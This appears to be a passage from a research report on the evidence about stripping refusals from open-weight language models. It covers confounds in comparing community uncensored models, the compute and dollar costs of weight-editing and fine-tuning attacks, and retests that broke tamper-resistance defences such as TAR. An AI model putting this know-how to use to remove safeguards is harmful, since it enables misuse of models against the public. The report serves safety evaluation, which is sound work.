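Comparing one modified model with its exact original is enough to show that further training can reach a behaviour. People often want to draw broader conclusions from public models, such as that one family resists tampering or that newer safeguards hold up better, but this requires comparing models that differ in several ways at once. A confound is a difference, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Removing duplicate copies and tracing each model to its original does not eliminate confounds.

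### Which models people choose to modify

People modify models they have heard of and can run. In the census in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 41% of entries have 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, about 1,750 of the 8,608 entries have 8.1 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could be just as easy to uncensor and still have few public versions, because few people own a machine that can load it.

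The counts also depend on which tools are available. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 first-hand uncensored models a month in the 22 months before an automated editing program appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Uncensoring a model had become easier, though the safeguards on existing models were no weaker.

Raw counts of fine-tunes make popular model families look easier to change than obscure ones, because more people fine-tune them. Dividing by the total number of community fine-tunes for each family reduces this bias. Suppose family A has 400 uncensored versions among 20,000 fine-tunes and family B has 20 among 500. A has 20 times as many uncensored versions, but they make up 2% of its fine-tunes, compared with 4% for B. These shares still depend on what people want from each family as well as on how hard it is to change.

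A better remedy is to apply one procedure to original models chosen for variety. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, did this with 24 models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They work at Cracken AI, which wants uncensored models for authorised offensive security work. The models varied greatly in how much refusal they lost, but the loss didn't depend on size. The concentration of public models around 8 billion parameters may therefore not bias the evidence much, at least for this kind of edit.

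### Phi's falling share

Phi's share of Sokhansanj's census fell from 3.5% to 1.4% while Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj took the drop as a sign of resistance and suggested that Phi's specialised training for reasoning may embed its safeguards more deeply.

Part of the fall in Phi's share follows from the growth of Qwen and Gemma. Over the same period, their combined share rose from 20.8% to 44.0%, which reduced the share left for all other families from 79.2% to 56.0%. If those families had all shrunk in proportion, Phi's share would have fallen from 3.5% to about 2.5% (3.5 × 56.0/79.2). That accounts for roughly half of the drop without any cause specific to Phi.

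Resistance and low demand could each explain the other half. A third possible explanation is that Phi lacks knowledge that users of uncensored models want. Its developers used other models to generate some of its training text, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found Phi to be an outlier in how its abilities relate to the amount of computing used to train it. Text generated to teach reasoning could easily leave gaps in other areas, though nobody has shown that such gaps deterred people who uncensor models.

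These explanations make different predictions. If Phi is resistant to having its refusals removed, an edited version should keep refusing. If it lacks the knowledge to answer, an edited version should comply but answer badly. If demand for Phi fine-tunes is low, ordinary ones should have become rarer along with uncensored ones.

Sokhansanj's compliance test provides no direct evidence about Phi, because none of its 25 models is a Phi. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Phi-4-mini and report that its refusals fell sharply in every subject they tested. This is direct evidence against resistance, though only for one small Phi model and one kind of edit. They also counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which is unreliable for edited models. Hawkins and colleagues found that a community fine-tune unintentionally made Phi-3 much more toxic, which also gives little reason to think its safeguards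 were deeply embedded. On this evidence, resistance is the least convincing of the three explanations. Choosing between the other two would require counting all Phi fine-tunes and testing an edited one's knowledge.

### Attempts that nobody publishes

People rarely publish a model that was supposed to stop refusing and didn't. Young's study gives an idea of how much this matters, because it reports all 42 main edits, including one that failed completely. The edited models still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average. If Young had published only the models that refused less than 10%, as a hobbyist would, 11 of the 42 would have appeared, with an average refusal rate of 4.5%.

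This filter would also have distorted comparisons between families. Six of the 11 edits that pass it come from the two Mistral Small models, which account for only eight of the 42 edits. Four of the ten original models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, would have had no published edits. A reader might have concluded that these four were resistant to editing, even though other people had already published versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that almost never refused.

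Because failed attempts are missing from the public record, uncensoring looks more reliable than it is, and models with no published success look harder to change than they are. Reweighting the published models can't fix this, because the missing attempts left no record to weight. An evaluator needs a source that records every attempt, such as a laboratory study with models and methods fixed in advance, or complete logs from people who agree to share them.

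Even a recorded failure may reflect the procedure more than the model. Hadetskyi and colleagues describe Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 as fully resistant to their standard edit. But they also found that changing which layers were edited could change the loss of refusals by up to about 70 percentage points on the most susceptible models. The two resistant models may therefore not resist an edit adjusted to them, and people who publish uncensored models have usually made such adjustments.

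### Several changes in one model

Some public models have been changed in more than one way, including several of the most compliant in Sokhansanj's test. The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its parents, which was also among the 20 models tested. Sokhansanj suggests that merging can make models less safe. That may be right, but another parent may have refused even less often than the merge, in which case averaging would have weakened the compliance the merge inherited from it. Telling these explanations apart would require testing every parent.

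10a Labs describes an AI service that commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model, whose maker used both fine-tuning and weight editing. The service reports a refusal rate of 2.2%. If that figure is right, the two methods together meet a pass mark of 10% refusals or fewer, and their combined cost is an upper bound on the minimum cost of meeting it. The result doesn't show that either method would have been enough alone. The model wouldn't count in a forecast restricted to weight editing without training.

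When a model has been changed by two methods but is named after one, crediting the whole effect to the named method overstates its power. A tester can separate the effects by comparing the original model with versions changed by each method alone and by both. Suppose the original refuses 90% of requests, the ablated version 30%, the fine-tuned version 20%, and the version with both changes 5%. Ablation lowers the refusal rate by 60 points when applied to the original but by only 15 when applied after fine-tuning, so a tester can't determine its separate effect from the finished model alone. Makers sometimes publish the intermediate versions. When they don't, an evaluator can report only the combined effect.

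### Models that start from different refusal rates

If an edited new model refuses more than an edited old one, its safeguards may be harder to remove, or it may simply have refused more to begin with. Young separates these possibilities by subtracting the difference between the originals:

adjusted change = (newer edited − older edited) − (newer original − older original)

The table applies this to the basic edit, which removes the difference between average activations. The figures are refusal rates and differences in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

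| Pair | Older model, before and after | Newer model, before and after | Raw change | Difference between originals | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8%, 47.4% | 89.9%, 74.3% | +26.9 | +13.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemma | 88.3%, 73.8% | 89.3%, 90.1% | +16.4 | +1.0 | +15.3 |
| OLMo | 83.2%, 33.5% | 84.1%, 68.3% | +34.8 | +0.8 | +34.0 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7%, 32.8% | 73.6%, 28.5% | −4.3 | +17.9 | −22.2 |

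The edit lowered the refusal rate of the newer Mistral Small model by 45.1 points and that of its predecessor by only 22.9. The two look almost equally easy to edit if we compare only the edited versions, because the newer model started 17.9 points higher and finished only 4.3 points lower. For Qwen, about half of the apparent increase in resistance existed before the edit. Accounting for starting rates barely changes the OLMo result, because the original OLMo models refused at nearly the same rate.

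Each of these figures comes from single runs, which can vary by several points. Averaging the three direction-based edits gives a steadier estimate. On that average, the adjusted change is −19.2 points for Mistral Small (95% interval from −34.1 to −4.2) and about −2 for the newer Qwen. The +13.7 in the table therefore doesn't show that the newer Qwen resists this whole class of edits.

The adjustment can mislead when refusal falls close to zero, because a model with a higher starting rate has more room to fall. The edit that preserves the size of the weights cut the older Qwen's refusal rate from 76.8% to 3.9% and the newer one's from 89.9% to 14.0%. Those are falls of 72.9 and 75.9 points, so the adjusted change is about −3, which suggests that the newer model was slightly easier to edit. But the newer model still refused at 15.6% of its original rate, compared with 5.1% for the older model.

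To avoid this problem, Young also looked only at requests that the original model had refused and measured the share that the edited model still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher for the newer OLMo than for its predecessor (95% interval 25.7 to 61.1). In the other three large pairs, it differed by less than 7 points, and none of those differences was distinguishable from zero. Both adjustments for the starting rate therefore support the finding that the newer OLMo resists these edits, but only one supports the finding that the newer Mistral Small is easier to edit. Young added both adjustments after setting out the study's hypotheses, which is another reason to treat the Mistral result as tentative.

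A forecast with a fixed threshold, such as that an edited model will refuse at most 10% of requests, can be checked using the final refusal rate alone. A claim that the developer's training has made refusals harder to remove also requires the refusal rate before editing.

### Where the test requests came from

The newer Gemma's apparent resistance to direction-based edits, 4.7 points across all 972 requests, came entirely from the 200 requests for malicious code, which Young had compiled. The overall figure is the weighted average of the gaps on those requests and on the 772 public ones:

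(200 × 49.3 + 772 × −6.8)/972 ≈ +4.7

The gap was positive only because of the malicious-code requests, which made up about a fifth of the total. Without them, it would have been negative. If Young had given the malicious-code set and the public requests equal weight, it would have been about +21 points.

The choice of requests also affects the starting refusal rate. Before editing, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 27.0 points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 5.7 points lower on the public ones. Perhaps Google trained the newer model harder against malicious code. A comparison that adjusts for the starting rate should therefore use the same source of requests before and after the edit.

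The choice of test requests can also make an edit look more successful. Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove only the cybersecurity refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's refusal rate for cybersecurity fell from 100% to 7% on the team's own test requests, but only from 88% to 51% on requests from three public sets. The team had assembled both its own test and the requests used to calculate the edit, so the two may resemble each other. The researchers' own explanation is that the lists differ in how clearly they separate cybersecurity from neighbouring subjects.

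An evaluator can report each source separately and fix each source's weight beforehand. A claim that holds on every source, such as the newer OLMo's resistance to direction-based edits, deserves more confidence. But the size of that gap still varied, from 45.2 points on the public requests to only 4.8 on the code requests, where many edited models had almost no refusals left to compare.

### Releases that differ in many ways

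A newer release differs from the older model in more than its safety training. The newer of Young's two larger Qwen models has 27 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, draws on earlier text differently in most layers, and, unlike the older one, can read images. The newer Mistral Small also reads images and has 40 layers instead of 56. In the smallest pair, the newer Qwen has 4 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion, so any difference between them could be due to size.

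The OLMo models are the best matched, with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers each. But three-quarters of the newer model's layers attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text, and its training also differed. The judge was another concern because the Allen Institute made both it and the OLMo models, using some of the same training data. With a second judge from another developer, the newer model's refusal rate was still 32.3 points higher after direction-based edits, compared with 36.9 points with the first judge.

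These differences could raise or lower an estimate. With four large pairs and at least five kinds of difference (size, depth, attention, image training and safety training), many combinations of causes would fit the results equally well. Testing the same four pairs on more requests would give a more precise measurement of each gap but would not show what caused it.

A researcher can correct for one known difference, as Young did for the rescaling step in Gemma and OLMo, and see how much of the gap remains. A stronger design compares models that developers built to differ in only one respect, such as the SmolLM2 variants that Agnihotri and colleagues tested. This makes the cause clearer, but such models are rare and usually small, so researchers may learn less from them about large commercial releases.

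Adding models to a comparison reduces confounding only if the models vary independently. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that a model's architecture and type of safety training were the most reliable predictors of how much refusal it would lose. Their 24 models came from ten developers, and models from the same developer often share an architecture and a type of safety training. If each developer had used the same combination for all its models, the study would contain about ten independent cases, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a training method from the effects of its developer's other practices.

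### Predicting from models that others have trained

Researchers have faced similar problems when using public models to study ability. Ruan and colleagues wanted to know how performance grows with training compute. Training many models from scratch would have been too expensive, and most families contain only a few sizes, so they combined 77 public base models from 21 families.

Their method assumes that a few underlying abilities explain a model's scores on many tests. In simplified form, for a model m in family f:

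S_m = θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

ln[p_m/(1 − p_m)] = β × S_m + α

C_m is the compute used to train model m, S_m is the model's underlying ability, and p_m is the task success rate the researchers want to predict. θ_f and ν_f can differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. β and α are the same for all families, so researchers can estimate them using models from different families. The full method uses three kinds of ability, which together explained about 97% of the variation in the test scores.

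Ruan and colleagues fitted the relationship to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 models released since. In both cases, predictions from the underlying abilities were accurate on several tasks, including some that people had thought unpredictable. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to results the researchers had already seen.

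For refusals, p_m could be the refusal rate after a standard edit, predicted from measurements of the original model such as its starting refusal rate and general ability. Ruan and colleagues compared prompting techniques in a similar way, fitting one curve without the technique and another with it. They also showed how to choose 10 to 20 informative models. Using such a set instead of the most popular models would reduce the bias towards originals small enough to run at home.

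Researchers would still need to show first that a few measurements predict how well refusals survive, which nobody has established. They would also need to apply several kinds of edit to each original model, since results from one edit may not carry over to another, and to keep the newest models out of the fitting so that they could serve as a test. Ruan and colleagues mostly studied ability without further training, and they acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for test questions leaking into training data or for differences within a model family.

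If such a relationship predicted well, a forecaster could use it without knowing why it works. Using it to advise a developer would still be risky, because a feature correlated with resistance may not cause it.

### Comparing models with the same base

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, looked for causal relationships between capabilities, using the scores of more than 1,500 models on six tests from a public leaderboard. They treated the base model as a confound. A fine-tune that started from a strong base may do well at both mathematics and following instructions even if neither skill improves the other.

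The same problem arises when people compare methods of removing refusals. In this invented example, fine-tuning works better on both originals:

| Original | Refusals after ablation | Refusals after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A, harder to change | 20% | 15% |
| B, easier to change | 5% | 3% |

Suppose people have published 100 models made by each method. Of the ablated models, 10 come from original model A and 90 from original model B. Of the fine-tuned models, 90 come from A and 10 from B. The average refusal rate is then 6.5% after ablation and 13.8% after fine-tuning. Someone who compared these averages without separating the models by original would conclude that ablation works about twice as well, even though it works less well on both A and B.

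To deal with this, Jin and colleagues analysed the fine-tunes of four popular Llama and Qwen base models separately for each base. They assumed that the links between underlying abilities can differ in strength between bases, but that the tests measure those abilities the same way for every base. The analysis suggested that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics.

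The researchers then tested part of this by fine-tuning three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. This supports a link from instruction-following to mathematics more strongly than the leaderboard data alone, because the researchers chose the training. The link from general problem-solving was less secure. When they added two smaller base models to the analysis, that ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following, while the other two stayed much the same.

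For refusals, a simple version would give each original its own starting level:

refusal rate after modification = level for that original + effect of the method + chance variation

Estimating the effect of a method this way requires several models made from the same original by different methods, all tested on the same requests. Young tested eight community releases of five originals, which is far too few. The 3,471 first-hand models in the 10a Labs census would be enough, but somebody would have to test them and find out how their makers changed them. If one method works better on some originals than on others, the formula would also have to include a separate effect for each combination of method and original, which would require more models.

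Comparing models made from the same original removes differences between originals, but it doesn't account for failures that were never released. If people who use ablation discard more of their bad results than people who fine-tune, ablation will look too good on every original. Jin and colleagues faced a related problem, because people may prefer to fine-tune Qwen models when the improvement is large and easy to see. Running every method on the same originals and reporting all the results would avoid this selection, but it would require making new uncensored models.

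### Which claims each confound threatens

| Confound | Claims it threatens | Claims it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| People choose popular models that fit home hardware | Comparisons of families by number of uncensored versions; averages meant to cover all open-weight models | Some procedure can reach the behaviour from a particular tested original |
| Makers don't publish failures | Success rates; typical refusal rates after uncensoring; resistance inferred from a lack of public versions | A verified public success; the upper bound it sets on the minimum cost |
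| One model contains several changes | The effect or cost of a single method | The combined result, if the forecast allows every method used |
| Originals refuse at different rates | A newer model's safeguards are harder to remove | An edited model meets a fixed pass mark |
| Results depend on the source of the requests | Claims about harmful requests in general; comparisons that reverse between sources | A result on a list named in advance |
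| Architecture, size and training change together | The reason why a newer release keeps more refusals | A particular release keeps more refusals after a particular edit |
| Different methods start from different originals | One method works better than another, judged from pooled averages | The change between one modified model and its exact original |

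## Estimating the cost of reaching a behaviour

A public fine-tune verified to show a behaviour puts an upper bound on the minimum cost of reaching it only if somebody knows what the maker spent. Most makers don't disclose this, and those who do usually give only the cost of renting processors for the successful run, which may be the smallest part of the total.

### What the bill includes

A person who changes a model pays for several things:

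- examples: the requests, and for fine-tuning also the answers, that the procedure needs
- computing time: the processor-hours of each run
- skill: the hours that a knowledgeable person spends setting up the work and fixing what breaks
- search: the runs that fail before one passes

A budget in dollars has to state which inputs it covers, since money can buy all of them. Suppose a run takes $4 of computing and ten hours of work by an engineer who earns $100 an hour. The run costs $4 without labour and $1,004 with it, so a forecast with a limit of $1,000 could be right or wrong depending on whether labour counts.

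An estimate should include the cost of searching, because failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs *a* and independently passes the test with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *a*/*p*. Young's study gives enough detail to estimate this. It includes 32 searches for an edit on eight models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, with each search run on one Nvidia H200 processor. The median search took 18.1 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81.0 minutes for an optimisation-based one. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, these median searches would cost about $0.90 and $4 respectively.

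Six of the 24 direction-based edits and four of the eight optimisation-based edits brought refusals below 10%. Dividing the average time and cost per edit by these success rates gives roughly 72 minutes ($3.60) per success for direction-based edits and 162 minutes ($8.10) for optimisation-based edits. These figures are averages over easy and hard models. On three of the eight models, no edit brought refusals below 10%, and repeating the same searches might never have worked.

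Checking the results took longer than producing them. Young's recorded jobs ran for 69.3 hours, with 32.7 spent on searching, 33.8 on evaluation and 2.9 on judging. Failed or aborted attempts took up 6.1 of those hours. One model wouldn't load until Young found a copy of the same weights packaged with the files the software expected. A problem like this uses almost no computing time but could easily stop a beginner.

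### The first model and the next one

Inventing a method costs far more than using it again. If F is the cost of inventing the method and writing the software, and v is the cost of applying it to one more model, then n modified models cost

total = F + n × v

Suppose the one-time cost F is $50,000 and the cost per model v is $5. The first modified model costs $50,005 and the thousandth costs $5. The average over a thousand models is $55, although no individual model costs that amount.

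Nearly all published figures are estimates of v, the cost of applying an existing method to a model, because researchers and tool developers have already covered F, the cost of developing the method. These figures are a good guide to the next model if existing software works on it. If the next model has a new architecture or a defence that existing software can't handle, someone has to develop a new method first. Young's correction for the rescaling step in Gemma and OLMo models is a small example, since it needed new mathematics and code.

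The distinction also affects how long a defence lasts. A defence that raises only F protects a model until one person publishes a way round it, after which the cost to everyone else is only v. Raising v makes every later attempt more expensive too.

### Figures from 2023 to 2026

People still quote cost figures from two 2023 papers. Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model, and Yang and colleagues, in *Shadow Alignment*, did the same to several smaller chat models. The table lists their figures alongside later ones.

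| Work | Parameters | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | 70 billion | Under $200 | Refusals largely removed |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Smaller models | 100 examples, about one processor-hour | Refusals largely removed |
| Morris, 2025 | 21 billion | 768 processor-hours | Refusals reduced, rate not measured |
| Young, 2026, direction-based edits | 22 to 32 billion | Median of 18 minutes per search | 6 of 24 below 10% refusals |
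| Young, 2026, optimisation-based edits | 22 to 32 billion | Median of 81 minutes per search | 4 of 8 below 10% refusals |

The $200 and $4 figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show how the price changed over three years. Lermen's team fine-tuned a model more than twice as large, and $200 was a ceiling on their spending, not an estimate of the minimum needed. Much of the difference comes from editing weights instead of training them, which also saves the work of writing or collecting example answers.

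The cost of a fine-tune can be a loose upper bound on the cost of reaching a behaviour if its maker had a different goal. Morris's 768 processor-hours cost about $2,300 at $3 an hour, roughly 2,500 times as much as a median direction-based search. Morris was trying to recover a base model and had no reason to look for the cheapest way to remove refusals.

Computing is now so cheap that a $1,000 limit on computing costs alone hardly separates models that are easy to train into a behaviour from those that are hard. If a defence made an $8 success 100 times as expensive, the $800 cost would still be within the limit. A lower limit, or one that includes labour, would be more informative.

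### Monthly output as evidence about skill

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* offers some evidence that more people change models when doing so takes less skill. Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, people who wanted to edit out refusals had to understand a model's internals and write code to find and change the relevant weights. An automated program then reduced the job to one command. The number of new first-hand models then rose to about 338 a month, from an average of about 89 a month over 22 months.

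The number of makers also rose, from about 640 to 1,055. An average of about 29 new makers appeared each month before the program and 92 afterwards, a 3.2-fold increase, compared with a 3.8-fold increase for models. Newcomers could therefore explain much of the growth in models, as one would expect if a lack of skill had been keeping people out.

Making a second model also seems to take less effort than it did. People who used the program published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals. About 49% of the program's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. One maker used the program on models from 72 families in 79 days. But people who planned to make many models may have chosen the program for that reason, so the program may not have caused all of the difference.

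Several other explanations could account for part of the rise:

- Demand may have grown, or developers may have released more models that people wanted to change.
- Output may already have been rising. An average over 22 months hides any trend, so the rate just before the program appeared could have been well above 89.
- People may have got better help from AI with programming. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a bad actor has a model that can do the engineering, a safeguard can only make its removal more expensive.
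- 10a Labs searched by keyword and examined everything by known prolific makers. Models from an automated program may be easier to find because the program labels them.
- Makers may have deleted many older models before 10a Labs collected the data in 2026, which would make earlier months look quieter than they were.
- The count is of repositories, not distinct sets of weights. A program that produces many candidate edits makes it easier for one person to publish several versions of the same model.

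In early 2026, people made 54% of new first-hand models with the program. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 183 models a month with it and 155 without it. Those 155 are 74% more than the monthly total before the program existed, so something else probably raised output too.

Missing labels weaken that conclusion. About 38% of all first-hand models are missing the name of the technique or of the specific tool, and the program may have produced some of them, so the true figure for other methods could be well below 155.

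The program's own contribution is also uncertain, because some of its users would otherwise have made their models with an older method. It therefore added fewer models than the total made with it. The series is reasonable evidence that automation reduced the skill and labour needed for each model, but it doesn't establish the size of the reduction.

### The same budget for every model

Experiments can hold effort constant across models and methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-trained models and five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. It used nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to altering internal activations while the model ran. Each combination of model and method had a search of 40 trials, for a total of 7,560 if every search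 was complete.

The study scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. From each search, it kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on a knowledge test. For every one of the 21 models, the highest harmfulness score across the nine methods was above 0.74. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

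Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model scored 0.64 before any tampering, and the base models had no safety training to remove. The figure of 0.74 therefore describes how harmful the models could become, not how much tampering changed them.

The limit on lost ability excludes versions that comply but know very little. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful after one kind of fine-tuning got only 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. However, the limit is only slightly larger than the test's margin of error. A model that starts at 45% is allowed to lose 4.5 percentage points, and with 560 questions the 95% margin of error on one score is about 4.1 points. Using the same questions before and after tampering reduces the noise, but some of the selected versions may have lost more than the limit allows.

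The six kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tuning produced average harmfulness scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so most would have worked for an attacker after a search of the same length. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but by less.

In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. With 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Lermen's 2023 result was therefore not specific to Llama 2. Hossain and colleagues don't report costs in dollars, and their budget is an upper bound, since fewer trials might have been enough.

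### Retesting claims of resistance

Developers can make a behaviour harder to reach through fine-tuning by training the model to resist tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures the result, and adjusts the model's weights so that the same kind of attack would work less well. The researchers tested the finished models with up to 26 attacks, which lasted 500 training steps by default.

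TAR made hazardous knowledge much harder to recover than RMU did. An ordinary Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU it scored 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average. With TAR, the average score after the attacks was only 35.2%. However, TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged across the three hazardous subjects tested.

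For refusals, TAR's benefit was much smaller even in the original paper. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful content succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. Anyone who cites TAR as evidence that refusals can survive hundreds of training steps is applying the result for knowledge to a different behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training hadn't covered.

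In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warned against relying too heavily on current methods for making safeguards resist fine-tuning. They retested the biosecurity safeguard built with one such method, TAR, and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning attack could recover the knowledge it was meant to block. TAR's strong result therefore depended on which attacks its developers had tried.

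Hossain and colleagues retested TAR on refusals. The public TAR version of Llama-3-8B had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Badly formatted answers account for 8 points of that gap, and incorrect answers account for the rest. Some of the TAR model's apparent safety may therefore result from damage to the model.

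The researchers also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended result on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, but the models scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attack.

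The defences did better when the attack was weaker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every tuned and untuned version of these two defences. A developer who tested only the weak attack could therefore honestly report strong protection. These defences may help against accidental damage or attackers with very small budgets, but they don't stop an attacker who can train for longer on more harmful data.

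The retests of TAR fit the wider pattern that Casper and colleagues describe. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of training steps. The best defences last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, although developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

Part of that gap may come from the different units, examples and steps. If each training step uses 32 examples, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so a claim of 10,000 examples could agree with a retest that broke the defence after several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the disagreement look larger. A forecast about tamper resistance should give the number of steps and the number of examples per step.

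Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may be a small obstacle, since Casper and colleagues note that they might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether difficulty obtaining training data would slow attackers. Models trained on filtered text can resist fine-tuning for longer, but how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge depends heavily on such data.

An attacker may also avoid fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. Well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that someone who runs a model at home can manipulate its prompts or internal activations much more cheaply than they can retrain it.

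A forecast that covers only changes to the weights excludes these cheaper routes, so a defence against fine-tuning may matter more in that forecast than in one that allows any method.

### When the developer runs the dangerous training

For behaviours that no hobbyist has had a reason to train, a developer can do the training itself before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert staff, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

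The team first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. The training needed only mild tuning, and it cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they collected specialist data and trained the model to search the web.

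The second stage had less dramatic results. In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

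OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below that level.

A skilled team's failure to reach "High" capability in a serious attempt with a large budget is much stronger evidence that it was out of reach than a lack of dangerous community fine-tunes. It still can't prove this, because people can keep trying with the released weights as data and techniques improve. OpenAI also judged the result while deciding whether to release its own model.

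Wallace and colleagues also concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. This comparison is weaker because they didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way. They acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst-case capabilities. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting it would probably strengthen their conclusion.

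Few other developers seem to have reported such tests. In July 2025, just before gpt-oss came out, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that developers of leading open-weight models rigorously evaluated them after removing their safeguards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no example besides gpt-oss. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions, but this test needed the released weights, so it could not inform the decision to release them.

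Developers can avoid some of this dangerous training by using public evidence. Earlier community fine-tunes showed that OpenAI could probably remove the refusals from gpt-oss at modest cost. They couldn't show how capable the model would become after expensive training on specialist biology data, because no hobbyist had published a comparable attempt. Measuring that capability was OpenAI's strongest reason to create a dangerous model and keep its weights private.

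## Three forecasts scored from start to finish

Scoring a forecast against public models takes six steps: fix the claim, find the models, trace their origins, measure the behaviour, look for confounds and give a verdict. Two forecasts about refusal can go through all six, because Young tested eight community releases on the same requests as the models edited for the study. A forecast about hidden goals becomes difficult to score at the second step, finding the models.

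### Cutting Olmo-3.1's refusals below 5%

The forecast is that "refusal in Olmo-3.1-32B can be cut below 5% with almost no loss of capability". The refusal rate is the share of Young's 972 harmful requests that the judge WildGuard labels as refused, and "almost no loss" means that the average score on Young's five benchmarks falls by no more than one point. The forecast allows any method and any budget. A real forecaster would have to set these terms before seeing any results.

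The original Olmo-3.1 refused 84.1% of the requests. Young's best edit refused 10.8%, which would not have confirmed the forecast on its own. But Young also tested a version someone else had published, which refused 0.7%, or 7 of the 972 requests (95% interval about 0.3% to 1.5%). Its average benchmark score was within one point of the original's.

An evaluator still has to be sure that this version came from Olmo-3.1-32B, and can check using Young's divergence measure, which is based on the original's answers to harmless requests. This release is one of four that refused less than Young's best edits. On average, those four gave each token of the original's answers only about 8% to 14% less probability than the original did. A model with a different parent would be unlikely to match the original's wording so closely.

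The 0.7% refusal rate depends on WildGuard, which nobody has checked against human labels on edited models, but WildGuard would have to miss about 86% of refusals for the true rate to reach 5%. Without the 44 requests that overlap with Young's editing collection, the rate would be at most 0.8%, which assumes that all seven refusals came from the remaining 928 requests. A separate classifier labelled 80.5% of the non-refusing replies across all eight community releases as harmful, so the releases did not avoid refusing by writing nonsense.

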